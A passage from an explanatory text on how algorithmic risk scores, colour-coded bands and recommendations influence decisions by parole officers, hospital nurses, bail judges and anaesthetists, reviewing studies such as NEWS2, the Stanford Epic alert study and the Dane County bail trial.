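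Part of each difference must reflect real risk, especially as the counts combine scores of 6 and 8. Still, officers who looked only at the number seem unlikely to change their decisions so sharply over so few points on a ten-point scale. But the label in Georgia was also the agency's standard level of supervision for that score, so an officer who accepted it may have been following policy rather than trusting the algorithm. The study cannot separate these explanations because it has no data from officers who saw the same scores without the recommended levels.

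Its main question was whether overrides affected rearrest. People whom officers supervised more strictly than the tool recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested within three years, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. Lighter supervision than recommended made no clear difference. According to Assamidanov and Powell, Georgia assigned officers to parolees at random, but officers did not override recommendations at random. Those they supervised more strictly were slightly older than the rest and had fewer drug and property arrests, which might have lowered their rearrest rate anyway, although they also had more convictions for violence. The result gives some support to officers' judgement but does not prove that stricter supervision prevented crime.

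### What bands gain and lose

If labels can change decisions in this way, designers need a good reason to use them. One reason is speed, since a busy official can take in "high" or a red square at a glance. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that judges' reasoning in bail hearings may naturally become rule-like under time pressure. A judge with a few minutes for each case will probably compare a number with some rule of thumb, and a band at least gives the judge a rule that somebody has thought about. Hospital alert thresholds and lenders' credit-score cut-offs are attractive for the same reason.

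Bands can also make decisions more consistent. Two judges who see a score of 24 per cent may apply different cut-offs, and a band gives them a shared one. This works only if judges follow it, and in Virginia many did not. The shared cut-off also creates a new inconsistency, because it puts someone at 24.1 per cent in the same band as someone at 60 but in a different band from someone at 23.9.

The argument about false precision is stronger. A figure of "23.7 per cent" implies that the tool can distinguish someone at that risk from someone at 25 per cent, and often it cannot. Stevenson and Doleac found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. A band removes the decimal but not the uncertainty, which matters most for people near a cut-off. In Virginia, a thirtieth birthday took 13 points off the score, enough to change the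 recommendation for some defendants whose lives had not otherwise changed. A rounded figure such as "about 25 per cent" would also avoid the decimal, without creating a label.

How much information a band loses depends on whether the reader's own cut-off is close to the designers'. The table uses the invented tool again, with its cut-off at 24 per cent and band averages of 18 and 32 per cent. Each row describes a reader who sees only the band and acts on its average risk.

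| How bad a missed event is, compared with a needless intervention | Reader's own cut-off | What the reader does | Cases the reader would decide differently with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times | 17 per cent | Intervenes in both bands | Everyone below 17 per cent |
| Four times | 20 per cent | Intervenes in the upper band | Those from 20 to 24 per cent |
| Three times | 25 per cent | Intervenes in the upper band | Those from 24 to 25 per cent |
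| Twice | 33 per cent | Intervenes in neither band | Everyone above 33 per cent |

The band is almost as useful as the number to the reader in the third row, and quicker to use. It doesn't help the readers in the first and last rows, who would make the same decision whichever band they saw. If they follow the label anyway, they are acting on the designers' view of the harms instead of their own. Printing the number beside the band would let them notice the difference, if they read it.

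## Colour-coded early warning scores in hospitals

Many hospital charts already combine a number and a band with colours and instructions. Nurses use these charts to notice when a patient is getting worse. They convert vital signs such as pulse and temperature into points, which add up to an early warning score. If the score is high, the nurse should escalate by bringing in someone more senior or more specialised.

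British hospitals must have an escalation policy based on an early warning score, according to *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues, 2016). The Royal College of Physicians launched the National Early Warning Score in 2012. By 2017 most hospitals in the National Health Service used it, and that year the College revised it as NEWS2.

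### From vital signs to a response

NEWS2 uses six measurements, each given 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2 points, so the maximum is 20. The table shows scores for a patient who is alert and breathing ordinary air.

| Measurement | Reading | Range that earns these points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 21 to 24 | 2 |
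| Oxygen saturation | 94 per cent | 94 to 95 | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 101 to 110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 110 | 91 to 110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C | 38.1 to 39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

In the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 means "medium" clinical risk and 7 or more means "high". At 6, our patient needs an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or an acute team nurse, who decides whether to call a team with critical care skills. If the pulse were one beat a minute faster, at 111, it would score 2 points and the total would be 7. The critical care team should then make an emergency assessment, and would usually move the patient to a unit that provides closer care.

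NEWS2 does not give a predicted probability, so a nurse cannot tell from the score how much more dangerous a 7 is than a 6. The College's report includes figures for 2,003 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, grouped by their first score in the emergency department.

| First score | Risk category | Prescribed response | Died within 30 days | Died or entered intensive care |
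|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | Ward staff assess and monitor | 5.5 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 5–6 | Medium | Urgent review | 11.3 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 7–8 | High | Emergency assessment by a critical care team | 13.3 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 9–20 | High | Emergency assessment by a critical care team | 27.6 per cent | 35 per cent |

The response changes sharply between 6 and 7, but the death rate rises by only 2 percentage points between those two bands. The death rate doubles at 5 and again at 9. But these patients all received hospital care, and those with higher scores may have received it sooner, so the figures could understate the danger of leaving someone with a score of 7 untreated.

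The College chose its cut-offs partly by looking at how often each would trigger an alert. It feared that hospitals would be overwhelmed if the score was too sensitive, and would miss the chance to treat patients early if it was not sensitive enough. Setting any cut-off means balancing needless interventions against missed events in this way, although the College did not express the balance as a ratio of harms. Other bodies have since tied further actions to the same bands. Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* reports that NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, now uses NEWS2 thresholds to set how quickly patients with suspected sepsis should receive antimicrobial drugs.

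### Colour, score and instruction in one chart

The NEWS2 observation chart colours each measurement according to the points it scores, with warmer tones for higher scores. Only a reading worth 3 points is red. A patient's total can therefore rise from 6 to 7, the threshold for an emergency response, without any red readings. A patient who is newly confused but otherwise normal has one red reading and a total of only 3.

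A nurse scanning for red would notice the confused patient first, while one comparing totals would go to the other patient first. The College gives more weight to the total. It originally required the same urgent response to any single red reading as to a total of 5, but experience showed that one extreme reading was a much less specific sign of trouble. A red reading now calls for an urgent review by a clinician, at a lower level of alert than a total of 5. The College also notes that a patient can reach a total of 12, and be in great danger, without a single red reading.

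A hospital that adopts NEWS2 introduces a score, a set of colours and a prescribed response together, so a later fall in deaths doesn't show which of them helped. The colours may have helped nurses notice abnormal readings, the total may have revealed several small problems that nobody had connected, or the rule that a doctor must come may have been enough by itself. In 2017 the Royal College of Physicians replaced red, amber and green with softer tones because some staff were colour-blind. The same revision added points for new confusion and a second scale for oxygen saturation, so the effect of the new colours can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

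Australian researchers faced the same problem in a before-and-after trial of a redesigned chart with colour-coded scoring. Unexpected admissions to intensive care and deaths both fell, but Christofidis (2015), in *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach*, notes that staff had also received substantial training and a new policy on monitoring vital signs.

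### Experiments on chart design

Laboratory experiments can change just one part of a chart. For *Observation chart design features affect the detection of patient deterioration* (2016), Christofidis, Hill and colleagues recruited 205 people who had never used a hospital chart. Each looked at 64 charts of real patient data, half of which contained one abnormal reading, and clicked either on any abnormal reading they saw or on a button marked "normal".

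Some charts had coloured bands behind the graphs to show which readings were abnormal. Others had plain graphs and listed the abnormal ranges in a separate table. The researchers also compared readings drawn as dots with readings written as numbers. They randomly assigned participants to see charts with the early warning scores either filled in or missing. The results below come from Christofidis's doctoral thesis, which includes the experiment. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

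| Design change | Scores missing | Scores filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured bands instead of a table: time saved | 3.9 seconds (3.4 to 4.5) | 0.7 seconds (0.3 to 1.1) |
| Coloured bands instead of a table: reduction in errors | 2.2 percentage points (0.8 to 3.7) | No clear difference |
| Dots instead of numbers: time saved | 2.2 seconds (1.8 to 2.7) | 0.4 seconds (0.1 to 0.7) |
| Dots instead of numbers: reduction in errors | 2.6 percentage points (1.2 to 3.9) | No clear difference |

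The coloured bands helped most when the scores were missing. When the scores were filled in, the bands saved less than a second, probably because participants could look for a score above zero instead of checking every graph. Colour and scores seem to help in much the same way, so adding colour to a chart that staff complete properly may bring little benefit. But the scores in the experiment were always correct, whereas on real wards they are sometimes wrong or missing, and colour could then be a useful backup.

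The experiment does not quite isolate the effect of colour, because the coloured bands also showed the abnormal ranges behind the readings, so participants didn't have to look them up. Grey bands might have worked as well. Replacing numbers with dots, a change unrelated to colour, reduced errors by about as much as the coloured bands did.

Another experiment in the thesis suggests that the benefit of colour depends on the layout. Forty-one nurses and 113 novices looked for abnormal blood pressure and heart rate readings on charts with and without coloured bands. They were faster and more accurate when the two measurements had separate graphs, and the advantage was greatest on coloured charts. Yet in an earlier survey, most health professionals said they preferred overlapping graphs and found deterioration easier to spot on them. Hospitals that choose a colour scheme based on staff preference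 could likewise end up with one that works less well.

Both experiments tested whether people could find an abnormal reading, which is information analysis in the four-stage model. They did not test whether colour changes the decision to wake a doctor. Helping a nurse see a problem four seconds sooner might have no effect on that decision, or colour might matter a great deal because ignoring a red mark is hard to justify afterwards.

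### Alerts on real wards

The best field evidence on what happens when a deterioration score crosses a cut-off comes from *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), which studied four general medical units at Stanford Hospital in California. The Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model, used 31 measures from each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reached 65, the software sent the patient's nurse and doctor an alert with instructions to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes, but it did not require any particular treatment.

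Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to compare patients whose highest scores were just above the cut-off with those just below it. About 950 of the 9,938 patients admitted were within 7 points of the cut-off and were included. The outcome was whether a patient had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, moved to intensive care or needed a rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. At the cut-off, the alert reduced the share of patients with at least one of these events by an estimated 10.4 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

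The software also calculated scores without showing them to staff, both before the alerts began and in units that did not yet have them. The researchers found no clear jump at 65 in those data, which suggests that the alert caused the later difference. However, the result depends somewhat on which patients the analysis includes. When the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the cut-off, the confidence interval contained zero.

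It is also unclear how much patients benefited. Rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care reflect staff decisions as well as patients getting worse. The meeting may have prevented deterioration, or it may have reassured staff that they could manage without calling the team. Deaths would help to distinguish these explanations, but the estimated effect was 0.4 percentage points fewer deaths, with an interval from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more, so neither a valuable benefit nor serious harm can be ruled out.

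The jump at 65 measures the combined effect of an alert, an instruction to meet and a checklist, as Gallo and colleagues acknowledge. A change of colour without these might have had much less effect. The analysis also includes every patient above the cut-off, whether or not the team met. If only half the teams had met, and the alert worked only through those meetings, an average reduction of 10.4 points would mean a reduction of about 21 points where the meetings took place.

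*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison covering 362,926 patient encounters, found that the Epic index was worse at identifying deterioration than the original NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand. At the high-risk threshold, the Epic index typically gave one hour's warning and NEWS gave eight. But the response a score prompts may matter more than its accuracy. A mediocre score could do more good than an accurate one if staff ignore the accurate one and the mediocre one gets a nurse and doctor to discuss the patient.

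The CONCERN project, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses, uses a model that looks for patterns in nurses' record-keeping that suggest concern and turns them into an early warning score for the whole team. Worried nurses tend to check a patient more often and write more comments, but colleagues rarely read the comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that nurses using paper could circle a reading in red or put a coloured sheet at the front of the chart, and that electronic records lack an equivalent signal.

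The protocol *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes a two-site trial that randomises groups rather than individual patients. Its outcomes include deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care. As at Stanford, comparing care with and without the tool cannot show which part of the display mattered. Also, if a warning from this tool makes nurses check a patient more often, the extra entries could raise the next score even though the patient's condition has not changed.

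Randomised trials of other warning tools have had mixed results. Gallo and colleagues cite a review that found only one trial of early warning scores that randomised individual patients. That trial detected no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes one randomised study of sepsis monitoring that reported shorter stays and fewer deaths, and another that found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes it measured.

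### Ignored alerts and false reassurance

Frequent false alarms can teach staff to ignore alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. Stanford chose 65 as its cut-off because precision (the share of alerts that a real deterioration follows) and recall (the share of deteriorations that an alert precedes) were both about 20 per cent at that score. About 80 of every 100 alerts would therefore be false alarms, and about 80 of every 100 deteriorations would occur without a prior alert.

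A precision of 20 per cent may still be good enough. Under the rule p > C1/(C1 + C2), a 20 per cent chance of deterioration justifies a meeting if missing the deterioration is more than four times as bad as meeting needlessly, and a short conversation takes very little time. But the rule treats each alert as a separate decision. If the fourth false alarm of a shift makes a nurse slower to respond to the fifth alert, some of the harm from that delay should be counted against the false alarms. A cut-off that looks sensible for one patient could therefore be too low for a busy ward.

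Low recall creates the opposite danger, because staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. A "low" NEWS score can reassure staff in the same way, but 5.5 per cent of the sepsis patients who first scored 4 or less died within 30 days. A nurse could treat a chart without warm colours as advice not to call anyone, much as Virginia's judges seem to have treated an empty box as advice against leniency.

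The College tries to prevent this by saying that concern about a patient should always override a low score. It also says that a nurse who thinks a score is too high should refer the decision to someone more senior, and that staff should record their reasons for not acting on a score. These rules make it easier to call for help than to stay silent, but they don't show how often a low score leads staff to dismiss a justified worry. To measure this, researchers would need to compare how often staff call for help about equally worrying patients with and without a low score on display. Neither Christofidis and colleagues nor Gallo and colleagues made that comparison.

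Staff also sometimes fail to escalate when the score is high. *Early warning scores* (Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between detecting deterioration and escalating care. Colour can directly help only with detection. A nurse may see that a patient is in trouble and still decide to wait, or call a doctor who is busy elsewhere. The College says that its system works only if staff with the right skills are available at all hours.

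*Impact of Electronic Versus Paper Vital Sign Observations on Length of Stay* lists scoring mistakes and poor compliance with escalation rules among the shortcomings of paper charts. Christofidis found that people calculated total scores less accurately when the chart had them first write down the points for each measurement. Electronic charts can do the addition and prompt the right response, but studies conflict on whether they improve patients' health.

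Compliance rates only roughly measure the score's influence, because nurses might have called a doctor about many high-scoring patients without it. Staff may also be right not to escalate. Some people with chronic lung disease are safest with an oxygen saturation of 88 to 92 per cent, because too much oxygen can harm them. Under the original NEWS, such a patient on the right amount of oxygen scored 3 points for low saturation and 2 for receiving oxygen. The total of 5 required an urgent response, and staff could not adjust the scale after a doctor had confirmed that the patient's saturation was right.

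The College also worried that staff would give these patients more oxygen to bring the score down. Raising saturation from 90 to 96 per cent would have cut the total from 5 to 2 while putting the patient in greater danger. NEWS2 has a separate scale for these patients, on which the same change raises the total from 2 to 4.

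## When officials override a recommendation

Hospital staff override an instruction when they see a high score and call nobody, and judges often override advice about bail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges released 54 per cent of the defendants whom an algorithm recommended detaining before trial. The advice still influenced the judges. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from "release" to "detain".

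### Advice in close cases

Both findings can be true because a recommendation changes the outcome only when the decision is close. Suppose judges release 85 of 100 defendants just below a cut-off and 71 of 100 just above it, where the tool recommends detention. If no judge reacts against the advice, 71 of every 100 defendants near the cut-off would go free and 15 would stay in jail whatever the tool recommended. The recommendation would change the outcome for the other 14, even though judges override 71 of 100 recommendations to detain.

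PBS Wisconsin described one such case from a 2018 bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin. The defendant faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The court commissioner called the choice a "close call" and followed the tool's recommendation to release him without cash bail. The man came to court as promised two months later but failed to appear about two months after that.

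How often judges override also depends on what they would have done anyway. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and the algorithm recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases. A judge who released 83 per cent of defendants whatever the tool recommended would override 83 per cent of detention recommendations and 17 per cent of release recommendations, or about 28 per cent overall. Judges actually overrode 54 per cent of detention recommendations and 12 per cent of release recommendations, or 18 per cent overall. They therefore agreed with the tool more often than that judge would, although some of the extra agreement would probably have occurred without it.

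Some of these overrides may not have been deliberate. Angelova and colleagues counted people as detained if they did not pay the bail the judge set, so a judge who set a small sum, expecting the defendant to pay it, could appear to have overridden a recommendation to release. They argue that setting money bail usually amounts to a decision to release or detain, but judges can be wrong about what someone can afford.

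The 14-point jump doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation either. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool based the new-arrest score on a total from 0 to 30, which the report did not show, and recommended detention for everyone with a 6. A defendant who crossed the cut-off went from "5, release" to "6, detain", so judges may have reacted to the score or to the recommendation. In Kentucky, where Albright could isolate the recommendation's effect, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

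In about 8 per cent of cases, the same report included a pretrial officer's advice to override the algorithm, nearly always in favour of detention. In about 10 per cent of all cases, defendants stayed in jail although the algorithm had recommended release, so some judges who seem to have relied on their own judgement may have been deferring to the officer.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

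A judge may override a recommendation because she prefers a different cut-off, or because she disagrees about which defendants are riskier. Only the disagreement about risk tests her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

difference = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the same number of people with the lowest scores

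Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested for a new offence. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of those 80, or 15 per cent, commit misconduct. If only 10 of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have done so, the algorithm's rate is 12.5 per cent and the judge does 2.5 percentage points worse. A judge who released exactly the 80 lowest scorers would match the algorithm's rate, no matter how many of the tool's recommendations she overrode.

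Some of those 80 low scorers were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. It is not safe to assume they would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score left out.

The court's rota offered a way around this problem. It assigned people arrested at about the same time to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge had released every defendant she saw who scored at or below some cut-off, their misconduct rate would be a fair estimate for everyone in that score range, including those whom other judges detained.

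Few judges release everyone, so the researchers drew a line through all the judges' results and extended it. Suppose judges who release 80 per cent of the group see misconduct in 16 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 15 per cent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives a misconduct rate of 14 per cent. The researchers repeated this at different cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate.

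The study analysed 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, decided by 62 judges. It estimates that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release, which amounts to about 300 more offences a year.

The method depends on the line staying straight beyond the data. To check the result, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, then considered the best and worst possible behaviour from everyone else. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also held when the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes, so judges do not seem to have done worse because they tolerated missed court dates to prevent violence.

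Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing people at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be below half. There is other evidence, though, that many judges ranked risk poorly. If judges detained the riskiest people first, lenient judges should see more misconduct among the people they release than strict judges do, but they found no such pattern.

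A judge who does worse than the algorithm overall can still be right in many individual cases, so these results do not mean that 90 per cent of overrides were mistakes. Every judge in the study received the recommendations, so the results also do not show that the tool failed to help. A judge who did worse than the algorithm may still have done better than she would have without it.

### What judges know that the algorithm does not

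The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. More and less skilled judges overrode it about equally often and for defendants with similar records, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored.

Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to the risk of misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey, they also considered demographic factors such as race far more important than the skilled judges did. Skilled judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and the defendant's ability to pay. A judge who sets bail without considering what defendants can afford may jail a low-risk defendant who is poor and release a high-risk one who can pay.

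Less skilled judges also became much more likely to detain people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. That case had no bearing on the risk those people posed, but it may have made violence seem more likely or reminded the judge how badly a release can end. Albright argues that lenient recommendations work partly by making a judge less liable for such mistakes. If so, a recent scandal could cancel much of that protection, even though the tool and its advice stayed the same.

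The judges' backgrounds explained little about which of them were in the skilled group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but this was the only clear result among several characteristics the researchers tested, and it could be due to chance.

Calling an override a mistake makes sense here because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, judges may also consider punishment and deterrence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, that in Virginia a defendant's job and marital status helped to predict when judges departed from the tool's advice. A judge who keeps a married man with a steady job out of prison may agree with the predicted risk but think that prison would do him and his family too much harm.

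### The Dane County trial

Unlike the mid-Atlantic study, a randomised trial in Dane County included similar cases in which officials received no recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor tool that more than 40 US counties use, for people at their first hearing after arrest. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that staff gave the commissioner a printout of the results only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate which cases got a printout, because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which would come next.

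The printout gave scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, a flag for a high risk of violent crime, and the age and criminal history used to calculate them. It also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the assessment itself includes no recommendation. The recommendation came from a separate set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, which combined the scores with the county's laws, policies and resources.

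Commissioners received either both the scores and the advice or neither, so the trial measures their combined effect. The prosecution and defence could also see the printout, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

The printout changed commissioners' decisions in opposite directions, so the totals barely differed. In the first year's data, commissioners chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of 948 cases with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the decisions with the tool's recommendation in every case, including those in which the commissioner had not seen it. The table shows how often commissioners decided against the recommendation.

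| What the tool recommended | Commissioner had no printout | Commissioner had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 cases (15 per cent) | 70 of 613 cases (11 per cent) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 cases (57 per cent) | 162 of 335 cases (48 per cent) |
| Either | 284 of 943 cases (30 per cent) | 232 of 948 cases (24 per cent) |

The printout raised commissioners' agreement with the recommendations by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2), reducing disagreement by almost a fifth. Commissioners became more lenient where the tool recommended leniency and stricter where it recommended cash bail, so the overall bail rate stayed the same. They still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

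According to the counts in the table, judges who received the recommendations followed them 76 per cent of the time, and commissioners who never saw the recommendations agreed with them 70 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the 70 per cent figure as the rate for judges who received them.

Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less when commissioners had the printout, and this effect was stronger than the shift towards the recommendations. A tool can therefore make decisions more consistent even if it hardly changes how strict they are on average.

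*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the full 30 months. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, commissioners chose a signature bond in 45 per cent of cases with the printout and 58 per cent without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, which means that many of these decisions became only slightly harsher.

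These changes had no detectable effect on new crimes, which occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the printout and 27 per cent without it. The researchers also found no significant effects on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores did not predict behaviour well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail rarely affects behaviour. They estimate that about 5 per cent of arrested people would offend or miss court under one bail decision but not under another. If the printout changed about 6 per cent of decisions, and such people were no more common in those cases than in others, it would have affected behaviour in about 3 of every 1,000 cases. A trial of this size could not detect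 so small an effect, so the lack of any effect on crime does not mean commissioners ignored the tool.

### Whether the decisions were more accurate

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the printout helped commissioners tell who needed cash bail. They considered two kinds of error, giving a signature bond to someone who then commits an offence and requiring cash from someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. The second kind cannot be counted directly, but they could still compare the two groups' error rates.

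Let q be the share of people who would offend on a signature bond, F the share who receive a signature bond and do offend, and C the share who receive cash bail. Commissioners then correctly require cash from q − F, and needlessly from C − (q − F). Adding the two kinds of error gives

error rate = F + C − (q − F) = 2F + C − q

Nobody knows q, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes, F was 22.4 per cent without the printout and 21.3 per cent with it, while C was 25.2 per cent without it and 25.6 per cent with it. The error rate was therefore about 2 points lower with the printout. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the first year's data are compatible with a useful improvement, no effect or some harm. Ben-Michael and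 colleagues also found no significant improvement.

They also found that following every recommendation would generally have led to more errors than leaving the decision to the commissioners, with or without the printout. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while commissioners required it in 25 per cent. Most defendants would not have offended anyway, so a stricter rule produces more needless bail even if it ranks defendants just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate, so their finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm need not contradict the Dane County result.

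The result also depends on how much weight each error gets. Ben-Michael and colleagues' error rate gives equal weight to a new crime and a needless demand for cash bail. Imai and colleagues conclude that the recommendations may be too severe unless the county gives enough weight to preventing new crime.

Dane County's commissioners may also have had better reasons to override. They had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family or past. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from the written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes and almost always took place without a prosecutor.

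### Frequent overrides and over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that people rely too much on these tools, partly because judges override them so often. But people can reject much of a tool's advice and still follow it at the wrong times. When the tool recommended cash bail in Dane County, commissioners required it in 52 per cent of cases with the printout and 43 per cent without. If some of the additional people would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble without paying, commissioners who followed the advice in those cases relied on it too much. The overall error rate can stay the same if a tool causes as many mistakes as it prevents.

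The review also cites evidence from Stevenson and Doleac that the Virginia tool's influence on sentences declined over time, as the effect of the scores did in Travis County. This is reassuring if judges were learning when to distrust the advice, but less so if they had stopped reading it and were ignoring good and bad recommendations alike. The override rate would rise in both cases, but overrides would become more accurate only if judges were learning.

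## Clinical tools that assess and clinical tools that recommend

The Dane County trial could not show what a recommendation adds to a score, but two studies at a Dutch hospital provide some evidence. Anaesthetists there first used a tool that displayed each patient's risk of nausea after surgery, and later used one that also recommended treatment.

### Assistive and directive tools

Medical researchers call a tool assistive if it shows clinicians a predicted probability and leaves the decision to them. A directive tool recommends a decision, with or without the probability. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues use these definitions in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (2018) and note that researchers expected directive tools to have more effect, although there was hardly any evidence for this. In the four-stage model, an assistive tool stops at information analysis and a directive tool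 continues to decision selection. Hospital early warning scores are directive because each score band has a prescribed response.

An output that influences clinicians more is not always better for patients, because clinicians who follow a tool more closely will take more of its good advice but may also take more of its bad advice. A study must measure both effects to show which form of output is better.

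*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that assistive tools, which only describe a case, can favour some goals over others even though they leave value judgements to the person. For example, a screen that shows the risk of nausea throughout an operation draws attention to nausea rather than to the side effects of the drugs that prevent it.

### Nausea risk without advice

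The Dutch model estimates the chance that a patient will feel sick or vomit after a general anaesthetic. Kappen and colleagues give the version they adapted for their own hospital, University Medical Center Utrecht:

log odds = 0.12 − 0.017 × age + 0.36 (if female) − 0.50 (if a smoker) + 0.60 (if sick after earlier surgery or prone to motion sickness) + 0.48 (if abdominal or middle-ear surgery) + 0.35 (if the anaesthetic is inhaled) − 1.16 (if going home the same day)

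A 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and gets carsick is having abdominal surgery under an inhaled anaesthetic. Her predicted probability of postoperative nausea and vomiting is 77 per cent (log odds of 1.23) if she stays in hospital afterwards and 52 per cent if she goes home the same day. An anaesthetist who sees either figure still has to decide how many preventive drugs to give her.

Kappen, Moons and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription*, randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see this probability on screen during each operation or to work as usual. They randomised doctors instead of patients because a doctor who saw the risk for some patients might become better at guessing it for the rest. They analysed 11,613 patients treated by 57 of the anaesthetists in 2006 and 2007, and excluded doctors who had treated fewer than 50 patients.

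Anaesthetists who saw a patient's predicted risk gave preventive treatments at about twice the rate of those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 2.4 times). They also matched treatment more closely to risk, giving more to high-risk patients and less to low-risk ones. Showing doctors a probability without a recommended action can therefore be associated with a large change in how they treat patients.

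But the anaesthetists who saw the probability also attended several teaching sessions about the model and the drugs, and after a year each received an email showing how many of their own patients had been sick. The control group got neither the teaching nor the email. Some of the extra prescribing may have come from these, and the trial cannot separate their effects from that of the probability.

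Patients hardly benefited when their doctors saw the risk, with 41 per cent feeling sick or vomiting within a day, compared with 43 per cent in the control group. The odds ratio was 0.97, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.10, so a fall of more than about 4 percentage points is unlikely, whereas the researchers had planned for a fall of 10. About 30 per cent of patients had missed at least one follow-up check, and the researchers estimated their outcomes statistically. Analysing only the complete records gave a similar result.

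One possible explanation is that the model was not accurate enough. If one patient who was sick and one who was not were picked at random, the model had predicted a higher risk for the first only 68 per cent of the time. Doctors in the control group were already giving more treatment to patients at higher risk, so the model may have added little to their judgement.

Another possible explanation is that doctors gave too little treatment to the patients who needed the most. They could choose from three drugs and an intravenous anaesthetic that causes less nausea, but mostly stopped at two of these four measures. The researchers had assumed that each measure would cut the risk by a quarter, so a 60 per cent risk would fall to 45 per cent after one measure, 34 per cent after two and 25 per cent after three. A doctor who gives one drug instead of none because the predicted risk is high has acted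 on the prediction, but has not treated the patient fully. The drugs may also work less well in ordinary patients than in the selected groups that earlier trials had studied.

### Nausea risk with a recommended treatment

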